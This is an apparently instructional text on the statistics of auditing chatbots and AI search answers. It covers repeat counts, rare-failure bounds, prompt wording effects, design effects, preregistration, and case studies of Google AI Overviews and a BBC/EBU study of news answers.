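If an auditor collects 20 answers from each account, the control account might get answer A 10 times and the tested account 18 times. The energy distance, without self-comparisons, is then 0.28. About 1.4 percent of shuffles give a score at least as large as the observed one, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 10 answers from each account and the same proportions (5 and 9 A's), that share rises to about 14 percent, and the auditor could not rule out chance.

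Shuffling individual answers is valid only if they are independent. If a company's experiment applies to a whole account, all the answers from that account share its effect. With one account per condition, the test might detect that effect, and the auditor would report it as an effect of age. The auditor can prevent this by assigning accounts to conditions at random and shuffling whole accounts.

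A permutation test that compares two conditions with equal numbers of accounts needs at least four accounts per condition to reach the usual 5 percent significance level, no matter how many questions each account asks. With three accounts per condition, there are 20 possible groupings, and each has a mirror image with the same score, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With four accounts per condition, there are 70 groupings, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

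### How many repeats an audit needs

Many audits look for much smaller effects than a change from 50 to 90 percent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot refuses a medical question more often for one kind of user than another, and the true rates are 10 and 15 percent. The usual standard is a test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent *power*, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The number of answers needed in each condition is approximately

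n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and 0.84 from the 80 percent power. Before rounding, their sum squared is about 7.85, so

n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.05² ≈ 683

The auditor needs about 683 answers in each condition, or 1,366 in all, for one question. The number depends heavily on the size of the difference:

| Rates to tell apart | Answers needed per condition |
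|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 197 |
| 10% and 15% | 683 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,562 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,316 |
| 10% and 11% | about 14,700 |

These figures assume independent answers. If accounts differ, the auditor needs more answers and should spread them over many accounts. The auditor also learns little about other prompts by repeating one, so an audit of a whole topic has to treat the repeats of each prompt as a group. The auditor should choose the number of answers in advance, because testing after every batch and stopping at the first significant result raises the false alarm rate well above 5 percent.

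### Screenshots and rare failures

People often report a chatbot's failures by posting a screenshot. A genuine screenshot proves that the chatbot can produce the answer, at least after whatever came earlier in the chat and with whatever the account's memory contained, but it can't show how common the answer is. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in every 1,000 answers to some question. If a million people ask that question, about 1,000 will see the advice, and any one of them could post a screenshot identical to one from a chatbot that gives the advice every time.

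When a screenshot of a dangerous answer appears online, nobody knows how many people asked the same question and got an ordinary answer. Even if an auditor had planned to ask exactly once and got the dangerous answer, the result would be compatible with any rate of dangerous answers from 5 to 100 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

Screenshots also make it hard to run a control. The "Bing It On" study asked participants for screenshots of their search results. Hannák and colleagues decided against this, partly because they could not have run the control search at the same moment. An auditor of a chatbot should save every run, including the unremarkable ones.

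A company's failure to reproduce an answer shown in a screenshot is also weak evidence. If the model gives the dangerous answer 10 percent of the time, the probability that ten new attempts all fail to produce it is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent.

To show that a failure is rare, an auditor needs many clean runs. If the failure has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the clean runs at the 95 percent level:

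p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 299 runs produce no failures, the auditor can conclude that the failure rate is below 1 percent. A limit of 0.1 percent requires 2,995 runs without a failure, and 0.01 percent requires almost 30,000. Allowing for one failure raises the number of runs needed for the 1 percent limit from 299 to 473. The plan should state in advance how many failures it allows, because an auditor who plans 299 runs, sees one failure and keeps testing until the results look good again has no valid bound.

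Companies also use repeats to test reliability, though not for failures this rare. OpenAI tested its o3-pro model with a "4/4" measure, which counts a question as solved only if the model answers it correctly in all four attempts. A model that answers each question correctly 90 percent of the time would pass about 66 percent of them (0.9^4). But one that fails once in 100 attempts would pass about 96 percent, so four attempts cannot reliably distinguish it from one that never fails.

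### Starting with a pilot

Chatbots answer many closed questions (those with a fixed set of possible answers) almost identically each time, so hundreds of repeats are unnecessary for these. Rufus did so in the dialect audit, and the graded runs that Wang, Baumann and colleagues compared disagreed only about one time in twenty. If each condition produces the same answer every time, one control account works nearly as well as it did for search.

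However, a low average can hide a few very unstable questions. A disagreement rate of one in twenty could mean that every question gets its usual answer about 97 percent of the time, or that 90 percent of the questions never vary while the other 10 percent split evenly between two answers, since 0.1 × 0.5 is also 0.05. In the second case, an auditor who repeated every question equally often would collect too few answers to the unstable questions and more than necessary to the rest.

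A closed format doesn't guarantee stable answers either. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) reports low consistency when small models answered standard multiple-choice questions repeatedly, even though each answer was a single letter. Small models may be less consistent than the large ones behind popular chatbots. But the near-ties that Yuan and colleagues found suggest that long reasoning can also make answers to closed questions vary.

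The auditor should therefore run a pilot to choose the number of repeats. The pilot could ask each question ten times in every condition, through the chat interface and from several accounts, and measure how often the answers disagree. It needs to cover every condition because the tested users' answers may vary more or less than the control answers, as in the example with A and B.

Running each question ten times will identify the most unstable ones. If the model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the chance of getting the same answer all ten times is only 0.2 percent. But if it departs from its usual answer 10 percent of the time, that chance is 35 percent. Ten identical answers show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the model gives other answers less than about 26 percent of the time.

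The auditor can then use the pilot's rates in the formula for sample size. Detecting a rise of 10 percentage points in how often a particular answer appears takes 112 runs per condition if the answer now appears 3 percent of the time, and 385 if it appears half the time. A stable pilot does not reduce the number of runs needed to rule out a rare failure. Showing that the failure occurs in less than 1 percent of runs still takes 299 runs without a failure, even if the first ten answers were identical.

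## Answers that depend on the wording of the question

A search engine auditor can take short queries from a list of popular searches, but no public record shows how often chatbot users choose each phrasing of a request. Someone who wants headphones might tell a chatbot who will wear them, what their budget is and what went wrong with the last pair, in any order and any tone.

Search Engine Journal describes a study in which 142 people each wrote a prompt about headphones for a family member who travels. The prompts scored only 0.081 on a measure of similarity in meaning that gives identical texts a 1. The answers had more in common. Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple each appeared in 55 to 77 percent of the 994 responses. An auditor could therefore identify the leading brands with fairly few prompts. It is much harder to find out whether a chatbot recommends Sony to women 5 percentage points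 less often than to men, because the choice of prompts alone could change the result by that much.

### How much wording changes the results

Wording was the subject of the dialect audit of Rufus, but in most audits it is a source of error. The early evidence suggested that this error was large.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only a prompt's formatting, such as the capitalization, spacing and punctuation of labels like "Passage:" and "Answer:". They tried ten formats on each of 53 classification tasks. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the gap reached 76 points with the model LLaMA-2-13B. Which model scored higher could also depend on the format. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format,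 the other led by at least 2 points in a different format 14 percent of the time.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested changes in wording that real users might make. They used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, and reworded only the question that introduced each proposition. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten rewordings, it gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral 7B did so on 14.

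Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and later researchers disagree about how much of the problem was ever real. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of it to rigid grading. The researchers first tested Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test, and counted the option it gave the highest probability as its answer. Its accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent across 12 prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the meaning of Gemma-2's written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point. An auditor whose software looks for "Yes" at the start of an answer could make the same kind of mistake by counting "Certainly" as a no.

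Individual answers can change with the wording even when the average score is stable. Hua and colleagues had people grade answers to 50 questions from each of six tests, with each question asked using all 12 templates. On 27 percent of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. The figure was 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. They present these figures as evidence of stability, which is fair for a benchmark score but less reassuring for an auditor who asks one medical question in one wording.

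Some of those changes could be ordinary variation between runs. To separate that variation from the effect of wording, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, had four models answer each question in seven equivalent wordings, five times per wording. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, two answers by Qwen-3 8B to the same wording differed in correctness 6.6 percent of the time, compared with 17.2 percent for two answers to different wordings. Rewording changed correctness more than repetition did in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, and in the twelfth the model got almost every question wrong.

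Larger models answer closed questions more consistently when the wording changes. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) measured agreement between answers to differently worded prompts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In one experiment, GPT-5 scored 0.95 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.96. In another, they both scored about 0.75, while the weaker open model Janus-Pro scored 0.05.

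Even recent models answer open-ended requests differently when the wording changes. *AlienBench* (2026) asked ten of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to describe an alien creature and counted how many of ten biological features departed from life on Earth. Across six wordings of the request, GPT-6 Astra's average ranged from 2.13 to 5.07 features and Claude Opus 5.5's from 3.80 to 6.57. The researchers called two wordings interchangeable if they ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave scores within one point of each other on average, and only one of the 15 pairs met both conditions.

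Each model gave only ten answers per rewording, so chance contributed to these differences. But chance can hardly explain why one wording raised the scores of all ten models, by 2.4 points on average. It asked for an "organism" on "a planet other than Earth" instead of a "creature" on "an alien planet". An organism can be a plant or a microbe, while "creature" suggests an animal, so the models may have responded sensibly to a slightly different request. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), 13 models wrote metaphors "about" time or "involving" time, and this more trivial change had little effect on most measures of variety.

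The evidence therefore doesn't support a single figure for prompt sensitivity. Wording may matter very little when a leading model answers a closed question, but in an open request it can change the answers more than the effect an auditor hopes to detect would. Some of that change may be a reasonable response to a different meaning.

### Forced choices and open answers

With a forced-choice question, researchers instruct the model to pick one of a fixed set of answers. Röttger and colleagues found 12 earlier studies that gave the Political Compass Test to language models, and 10 of those studies forced a choice. Researchers disagree about whether the results are evidence of how chatbots treat politics in ordinary use.

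*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends fixed answer options as a consistent and practical basis for large comparisons, though it accepts that they miss much of a political view. It also cites earlier research in which models leaned the same way on several different questionnaires.

Röttger and colleagues object that the instruction to pick an option changes the behavior it is supposed to reveal. Without it, three of the four GPT models they tested never picked an option. They read 100 answers from ten models that picked no option, and found that 63 argued both sides and six refused outright. The questionnaire has no neutral option, so it cannot record a balanced answer. Different ways of forcing a choice also had different effects. Adding "or I will lose my job" made one version of GPT-3.5 comply more often but made the Llama 2 models stop complying. The GPT-4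 models hardly ever chose an option under any instruction.

They then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B for open answers, such as a blog post that took a clear stance on the same proposition. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice format to mostly disagreeing in open text on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model changed from disagreement to agreement on any proposition.

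Such a one-sided result suggests that the models tend to agree with whatever statement a questionnaire presents. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) identifies this tendency, called acquiescence bias, as a weakness of agree-disagree scales. The bias would also complicate another of Röttger and colleagues' findings, that open answers were generally further to the right on economics and more libertarian. If the models agree less when they write freely, the direction of the shift depends on which statements the questionnaire contains. An auditor can test for the bias by presenting each statement and its opposite, since agreeing with both shows a tendency to agree rather than a political position.

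Open answers can differ from forced ones for other reasons too. A model that must reply with a label picks it before writing any argument, and the order of the options may influence the choice. Writing a blog post is also a different task from answering a survey, so a model may argue in a post for a view that it would not select from a list. Findings on the direction of the effect are mixed. *GYROval* (2026) cites one study in which forced answers became nearly random after correction for the order and labels of the options, another in which cultural patterns grew stronger without fixed options, and a third that found the formats fairly consistent.

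The dispute is partly about what an audit should estimate. The Dutch data protection authority asked chatbots to name three parties for each fictitious voter, which forces a choice, but real voters might ask for the same thing. Few people ask a chatbot to rate its agreement with a proposition about free markets on a four-point scale. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) took an approach better suited to auditing ordinary political conversations. It varied the wording of questions from the World Values Survey, let the models answer in open text, and used software to classify the stance of each answer.

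### Prompts as a sample

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a chatbot refuses medical questions. The auditor writes 20 questions and asks each one 100 times. The 2,000 answers give a precise refusal rate for those 20 questions, but other medical questions could have very different rates, and the auditor can't measure those by repeating the same 20.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats test questions as a random sample from a larger pool. For k prompts with m answers each, the variance of the average result is

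Var = (B + W/m) / k

B is the variance in true refusal rates between prompts, and W is the average variance between repeats of the same prompt. More repeats shrink only W/m, while more prompts shrink the contributions of both B and W/m.

The correlation between answers to the same prompt, r, is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts:

r = B / (B + W)

If half of the prompts always produce a refusal and the other half never do, r is 1 and running a prompt more than once adds no information. When all prompts have the same refusal rate, r is 0 and repeating a prompt is as useful as trying a new one.

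Dividing the variance above by the variance of km independent answers gives the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces this formula to Kish's work on survey sampling in 1965. The formula gives the design effect, which is how many times more answers a study needs because they come in groups. With 10 repeats per prompt and r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. An auditor would need 683 independent answers in each condition to tell a refusal rate of 10 percent from one of 15 percent. With this grouping, the auditor needs about 3,760 in each condition, or 376 prompts with 10 answers each.

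| Repeats per prompt | Prompts per condition | Answers per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 683 | 683 |
| 2 | 513 | 1,026 |
| 5 | 410 | 2,050 |
| 10 | 376 | 3,760 |
| 100 | 345 | 34,500 |

In this example, the auditor needs at least 342 prompts, no matter how many times each is repeated. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu asked ChatGPT eight questions. With r = 0.5, even unlimited repeats of eight questions would be worth only 8/0.5 = 16 independent answers for a claim about political questions in general. If good prompts are plentiful, asking many of them once or twice is the most efficient design. The auditor still needs repeats to estimate r and to find prompts whose answers are unstable.

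The assumed value of 0.5 is realistic, but r varies widely. The TruthfulQA figures from Faghih and colleagues imply that wording accounted for 1 − 6.6/17.2, or about 0.62, of the variance within a question. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated the same items ten times, and r ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 on one test, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports agreement of about 0.97 between ten runs when Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the same survey respondents, but only 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini on one question. Those runs used a low temperature, so an auditor should estimate r from a pilot in the chat interface.

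Żatuchin (2026) applied this correction to real results in *Who Gets Named*. The audit sent 120 prompts, such as requests for the best real estate agent in a city, to four models with web search, five times each, and measured how often the answers named an individual professional. With 20 answers per prompt and a correlation of r = 0.258 between answers to the same prompt, the design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. The correlation would probably have been higher if all 20 answers had come from one model.

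Nine of the English prompts had exact translations into a local language. The models named someone in 66 of 180 answers to the English versions and 28 of 180 answers to the translations. A standard test that treats all 360 answers as independent gives a p-value of 0.000007. When Żatuchin corrected for the answers coming from only nine pairs of questions, the p-value rose to 0.074.

### The same prompts in both conditions

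The 376-prompt figure applies when each condition has its own prompts. If the account with a declared age of 25 happens to get more questions that chatbots usually refuse, it will have a higher refusal rate even if age makes no difference. Sending the same prompts from both accounts removes this problem, because the auditor can compare the two accounts on each prompt and average the differences.

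How much this saves depends on c, the correlation between the prompts' true refusal rates in the two conditions. The number of prompts needed becomes

683 × [r(1 − c) + (1 − r)/m]

With r = 0.5, m = 10 and c = 0.9, this is 683 × (0.05 + 0.05), or 69 prompts, and 690 answers per condition instead of 3,760. If c is only 0.5, the auditor needs 205 prompts. Pairing helps less in that case because the effect of age itself varies from prompt to prompt, and the auditor needs more prompts to estimate its average. Miller recommends the same pairing for comparing models. (In Miller's example with a correlation of 0.5, the paper puts the reduction in variance at a third, but its formula gives a half.)

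For the permutation test, the auditor also has to preserve the pairing by shuffling the condition labels only within each prompt. Żatuchin compared four models this way, since all of them had answered the same prompts. Grok named an individual in 38.0 percent of answers and Gemini in 9.3 percent, and none of 20,000 shuffles produced differences between the models as large as the real ones. Even with paired prompts, the auditor still needs several accounts per condition.

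### Where the prompts come from

All of these calculations describe only the pool the prompts came from. If an auditor invents the prompts, users may not ask anything similar, however narrow the margin of error. Search Engine Land's list of questions still open after the headphones study includes how many prompts are needed to represent a market.

Conversation logs come closest to real use because they preserve vague requests, spelling mistakes and irrelevant details, and show roughly how common each kind of request is. But public logs such as WildChat contain only conversations that users agreed to share, so they probably include too few embarrassing or private questions. Logs also go out of date, and many messages make no sense without the earlier conversation.

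An audit's results also depend on the mix of requests, not just their wording. In *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), ChatGPT searched the web for 18 of 23 real prompts with a commercial purpose but for only 2 of 55 that asked for information. An audit of shopping questions would therefore mostly test answers based on web searches, even if most people use the chatbot for something else.

When the logs contain too few prompts on a topic, the auditor can ask people to write some, as in the headphones study, or have a language model rephrase a few originals. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite each instruction under five strategies, one of which changed the tone to legal, academic or casual. Faghih and colleagues generated rewordings with GPT-4.1-mini, removed near-copies and had other models check that the meaning was unchanged. Human annotators agreed with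 those checks on 97 to 98 percent of the pairs they examined.

Paraphrase sets are well suited to measuring the effect of wording alone. Each paraphrase must pass a check for equal meaning, so it contains the same facts as the original. Two real people with the same need will mention different facts, so a paraphrase set probably underestimates how much answers differ between users.

Templates give the auditor the most control. Żatuchin filled sentences such as "Recommend a [category] in [city]" with different professions and places, so cities could be compared easily. But any peculiarity of the sentence affects every prompt made from it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that prompts from one template or paraphrase family tend to get similar results, so the design effect applies to the whole family as well as to repeats of a single prompt. Putting fifty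 cities into one sentence therefore provides less information than fifty independent prompts would. Miller found a similar problem in DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was three times the one that ignored the grouping.

The template alone can also determine the result. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026), which describes a platform that tracks brands in chatbot answers, separates questions that name a brand from those that don't. A question about whether Nike makes good running shoes will nearly always get an answer that mentions Nike, so the platform leaves brand names out of the first prompts it generates for a customer.

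### Searching for the worst prompts

An auditor looking for dangerous answers may prefer *adaptive selection* to a representative sample. With this method, earlier results determine which prompt to test next, so fewer queries go to prompts that look harmless.

Sclar and colleagues used a method of this kind, called Thompson sampling, to find the best and worst formats. The program counts right and wrong answers for each format and draws a random accuracy that is plausible given that count. It tests the format with the highest draw on a few more questions, updates the count and repeats. This favors formats with good records but still gives those with few results a chance. After using half its budget, the program switches to searching for the lowest accuracy. A search through 320 formats with GPT-3.5 cost less than $10 per task on average. An auditor could search for failures the same way by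 replacing formats with prompts and accuracy with the rate of dangerous answers.

The failure rate across all the answers from such a search is useless as an estimate for ordinary users, because the program concentrates its queries on the worst prompts. The measured rate for the worst prompt is also too high, since the search favors prompts that failed by bad luck. If 50 prompts all have a true failure rate of 10 percent and the auditor asks each one ten times, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one will fail three or more times. The auditor should therefore retest the selected prompts and report only the new answers.

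### Fixing the set before seeing the answers

An auditor who tries several wordings and reports the most striking result is also selecting prompts, but unlike adaptive selection, this follows no stated rule, so readers cannot see it or correct for it. If a declared age has no effect and the auditor tests it with 20 independent prompts at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. Auditors can select prompts this way without intending to mislead, because it is easy to dismiss a prompt as badly worded when it produces a dull answer.

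The remedy is to set the prompts, the number of repeats and the rules for excluding answers before collecting any data, and then to report the results for every prompt. The auditor can deposit a dated copy of this plan with a third party and publish it after the audit, so that the company cannot prepare for the questions. Żatuchin set the prompts in advance and printed all 120. The first 600 calls to OpenAI's model had run without web search, so Żatuchin collected them again before the analysis and disclosed the change. A plan made in advance still allows such corrections and lets readers see them.

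*Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) measured how much a model's analyses of customer feedback changed from run to run. The researchers fixed the wording of three prompts and decided in advance to continue with whichever produced the most stable themes. This rule prevented them from choosing a prompt to suit their conclusion, but it still favored stable results, so the study will understate how much an ordinary user's results vary.

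The plan also has to specify the grading method in advance. Żatuchin matched the same 2,400 answers against a list of 939 professionals and found a named person in 114 of them. A set of rules that recognized names without the list found a named person in 619. An auditor who had not committed to one method could therefore report a rate of 5 percent or 26 percent from the same answers.

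## What to measure when there is no ranked list

An auditor of free-text answers has to choose what to count, and that choice can change the result. Żatuchin graded the same answers in two ways and got rates of 5 and 26 percent. Search auditors rarely had this problem because they could count links and positions. Any two of them who computed the Jaccard index, or Kendall's tau, from the same saved pages would get the same number.

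| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| How often an item appears | Whether users hear of a company, product or party | Whether the answer praises it or warns against it |
| Overlap and entropy of recommended items | How similar or varied the lists are | Which items account for a difference |
| Overlap of cited sources | Whether two answers link to the same websites | Whether the sources support the answers |
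| Refusal rate | How often users get no answer | Whether refusing was right |
| Accuracy of individual claims | Factual errors | Omissions |
| Rated tone or stance | Attitude toward the subject | Factual errors |
| Similarity of text embeddings | Overall change in wording and meaning | What changed and whether it matters |

### Repeated lists of five recommendations

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot for five holiday destinations, 200 times from accounts with a declared age of 25 and 200 times from accounts with a declared age of 55. The auditor merges different names for the same place, counts each place at most once per answer, and divides by the number of answers. With invented numbers, the result might be:

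| Destination | Age 25 | Age 55 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 82% | 80% | −2 |
| Kyoto | 64% | 66% | +2 |
| Bangkok | 58% | 30% | −28 |
| Vienna | 22% | 51% | +29 |
| All others combined | 274% | 273% | −1 |

Each column adds up to 500 percent because every answer names five places. If the answers are independent, the 95 percent margin of error is about 9 points for Bangkok and 8 for Lisbon, so the chatbot recommends Bangkok less often to older users, but the gap for Lisbon could easily be due to chance.

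Comparing positions could completely miss a difference in how often the model mentions a city. If Bangkok comes second whenever it appears, its average position is 2 for both younger and older users, even though the model mentions it to older users about half as often.

With dozens of destinations, a few appearance rates will differ by chance, so the auditor should first test the lists as a whole, using energy distance and a permutation test. If the test finds a difference, the auditor can compare appearance rates to see which destinations account for it.

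In their survey of 800 chatbot users, Wang and colleagues used two simple measures of variety alongside entropy. They counted the distinct items in 100 lists of five, a number from 5 to 500, and they averaged the appearance rates of the five most common items, an average from 1 to 100 percent. These measures can show that real users get more varied answers than the API gives, as with Tesla, but they don't depend on which items appear. If every 25-year-old gets the same five beach resorts and every 55-year-old gets the same five spa towns, the entropy is ln 5 for both groups, even though their lists share no items.

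### Where part of a ranking survives

Shopping assistants often show products in a fixed order, and many chatbots number the links they cite. If users see the order and are likely to start at the top, the auditor can use rank-biased overlap to compare positions, as in search audits. The auditor should still measure the appearance rate first, because an item has no position in the answers that leave it out.

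Citation numbers need more caution because they often follow the order of the sentences they support, so the first link may just belong to the first sentence. The number of links can also mislead. BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico in which Perplexity, an AI search service, listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT. The text referred to only three of them, and the others included a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak. An auditor who compared all nine links with another answer's links would mostly be comparing pages that the text never referred to.

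It is therefore better to record links attached to particular statements separately from other links, and to check that they work. Several assistants in the same study produced plausible links to pages that did not exist. The auditor must also decide whether two articles from one website count as the same source.

### Refusals, claims and similarity

A refusal rate seems easy to measure, but an answer can decline one part of a request and fulfill another, or give general information instead of the advice the user wanted. The auditor needs a rule for each case before grading. A low rate is also not necessarily good. The four assistants in the BBC/EBU study refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, and the study's authors saw this partly as overconfidence. (Tracking refusals over time raises further problems, because the system itself may change.)

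To measure accuracy, the auditor can split each answer into separate claims and check them one by one. The error rate depends on whether the auditor reports the share of claims that are wrong or the share of answers that contain an error. If each claim has an independent 3 percent chance of being wrong, an answer with three claims has a 9 percent chance of containing an error (1 − 0.97^3), and an answer with ten claims has a 26 percent chance. A chatbot that gives longer answers will therefore look worse on the second measure, even if its claims are equally reliable.

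Checking each claim separately also misses omissions. ChatGPT told VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. Both numbers match the source, but researchers had examined only 29 of the events in detail. Climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, which suggests the opposite conclusion.

For a general measure of change, an auditor can use *text embeddings*. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and places texts with similar meanings close together. The usual measure of closeness between vectors u and v is cosine similarity:

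similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of the vectors. Embeddings don't require the auditor to choose categories beforehand, so they can reveal differences the auditor did not expect. But two answers about eating feta during pregnancy may have very similar embeddings because they share a subject and most of their words, even if one calls it safe and the other unsafe. A person or another model still has to read the answers to find out what changed.

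### Pregnancy and baby care on Google

In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) examined two kinds of direct answer that can appear on the same page of search results. A *featured snippet* is a passage Google copies from a web page, and an *AI Overview* is a summary a language model writes from several pages.

The researchers started with 10.4 million distinct queries from Bing. They kept those that had at least three words and contained words such as "baby" or "pregnant", and removed near-duplicates. They then used GPT-4o mini to exclude queries about animals, celebrities and other unrelated subjects, which left 9,516. Its labels matched theirs on all 50 queries they had labeled by hand. For each topic, they took at most 100 complete questions of each of six types, such as "when" and "how to", for a total of 1,037.

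To test whether the user's wording influenced the answers, they also chose 157 yes-or-no questions and wrote a neutral, a positive and a negative version of each. For example, the neutral "Can infants have juice?" became the positive "Is it safe for infants to have juice?" and the negative "Is it unsafe for infants to have juice?" These 471 questions and the other 1,037 made a full set of 1,508. An automated Chrome browser, not logged in to Google, sent them from a New York address on April 8 and 9, 2025.

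AI Overviews appeared for 84 percent of the questions and featured snippets for 32.5 percent. Both appeared on 322 pages. For these pages, human coders judged whether the two answers were consistent, under written rules with three kinds of inconsistency:

- A *binary contradiction* means that both answers cannot be true, as with "safe" and "unsafe".
- A *numeric mismatch* means that times, amounts or likelihoods differ.
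- The remaining category covers other problematic mismatches, such as different conditions, different levels of risk, or an answer to a different question.

Three coders first judged the same 100 samples. Hu and colleagues measured their agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It is more informative than the percentage of matching labels when one label is rare. If two coders each mark 10 percent of answers at random, they will disagree on only 18 percent (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Two coders who each mark 10 percent after reading the answers, and disagree on 6 percent, would have an alpha of 1 − 0.06/0.18, or 0.67, even though 94 percent of their labels match.

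Alpha was 0.74 for consistency. Two coders judged the other measures, with alphas of 0.98 for relevance, 0.84 for warnings to consult a doctor, and 0.81 for tone. The alpha for warnings comes from only 30 samples. If these resembled the full set, about three contained a warning, so one more disagreement would have lowered alpha considerably.

The coders found inconsistencies on 32.3 percent of the 322 pages. Numeric mismatches accounted for 18.7 percentage points, other mismatches for 11.8, and binary contradictions for 1.8. When the coders compared only the sentences that Google highlights, the total rose to 40.7 percent.

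The 32.3 percent figure covers much more than cases where Google contradicts itself. In one numeric mismatch, the AI Overview stated that most babies can start cereal at around six months, while the snippet stated that a child can eat various foods, including cereal, by seven or eight months, and both can be true. Even the binary contradictions can depend on a missing condition. One AI Overview called feta potentially unsafe in pregnancy and a snippet listed it among safe foods, but the main danger comes from feta made with unpasteurized milk. The broad measure is still useful because a parent who reads only one of those answers could make a harmful choice.

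The rate also depends on the mix of questions. Numeric mismatches occurred on 57.4 percent of the pages for "when" questions. The 471 rewritten versions raised the share of yes-or-no questions from 28 percent of the complete questions the researchers had found to 44 percent of the final set. A sample that matched the mix of real searches could give a different overall rate.

Most answers were relevant to the question (96.6 percent of AI Overviews and 88.7 percent of snippets). Only 11 percent of AI Overviews and 7 percent of snippets advised consulting a medical professional. Hu and colleagues consider this worryingly low but accept that no standard exists for which questions need this advice. A question about how long baby acne lasts, for example, may not need it.

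The researchers could still assess sources by counting links. Among the 144 most frequently cited websites, low-credibility sites such as shops and social media supplied 17 percent of the links in AI Overviews and 9 percent of those in snippets, compared with 35 percent in the ordinary search results. By this measure, the direct answers used better sources than the ordinary results below them.

To test the effect of wording, the coders rated the tone of AI Overviews for the 118 questions where all three versions produced one. They found no significant link between the tone of the question and the tone of the answer (p = 0.08). This is weak evidence that no link exists, particularly since the test treated the 354 answers as independent instead of comparing the three versions of each question. The wording did affect how often snippets appeared. They accompanied 48 percent of the negative questions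 but only 25 percent of the neutral ones.

The researchers also found 157 AI Overviews that were in the page code but that Google had hidden from users. Of these, 16 percent had low relevance, compared with about 1 percent of the visible ones, and many contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. Auditors who saved all the text in the page code would have graded answers that no user saw.

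Hu and colleagues note that the text of AI Overviews often changes between identical searches. In an earlier test, they compared answers across five US cities and found no significant differences. But their main collection has no noise floor for the AI Overviews because it didn't repeat questions, so we can't tell how often two answers to the same question would be inconsistent.

### News answers in 14 languages

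The BBC/EBU study covered more systems and used many more graders. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organized 22 broadcasters in 18 countries to test the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They chose 30 questions from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", favoring those that most of the broadcasters had published something about. Between May 24 and June 10, 2025, each broadcaster put the questions to all four assistants, in a new chat each time. One Finnish broadcaster did this in two languages, which made 23 sets and 2,760 possible answers (23 × 30 × 4). Journalists rated 2,709 of them.

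In all, 271 journalists rated the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They assessed each answer's accuracy, sourcing and separation of opinion from fact, any opinions it added to the broadcaster's reporting, and whether it gave enough context. Each rating was "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". For accuracy, a significant issue was one that could materially mislead the reader.

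The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of answers. Sourcing was the most common problem (31 percent), followed by accuracy (20 percent) and context (14 percent). Gemini had significant issues in 76 percent of its answers, compared with 30 to 37 percent for the other three assistants.

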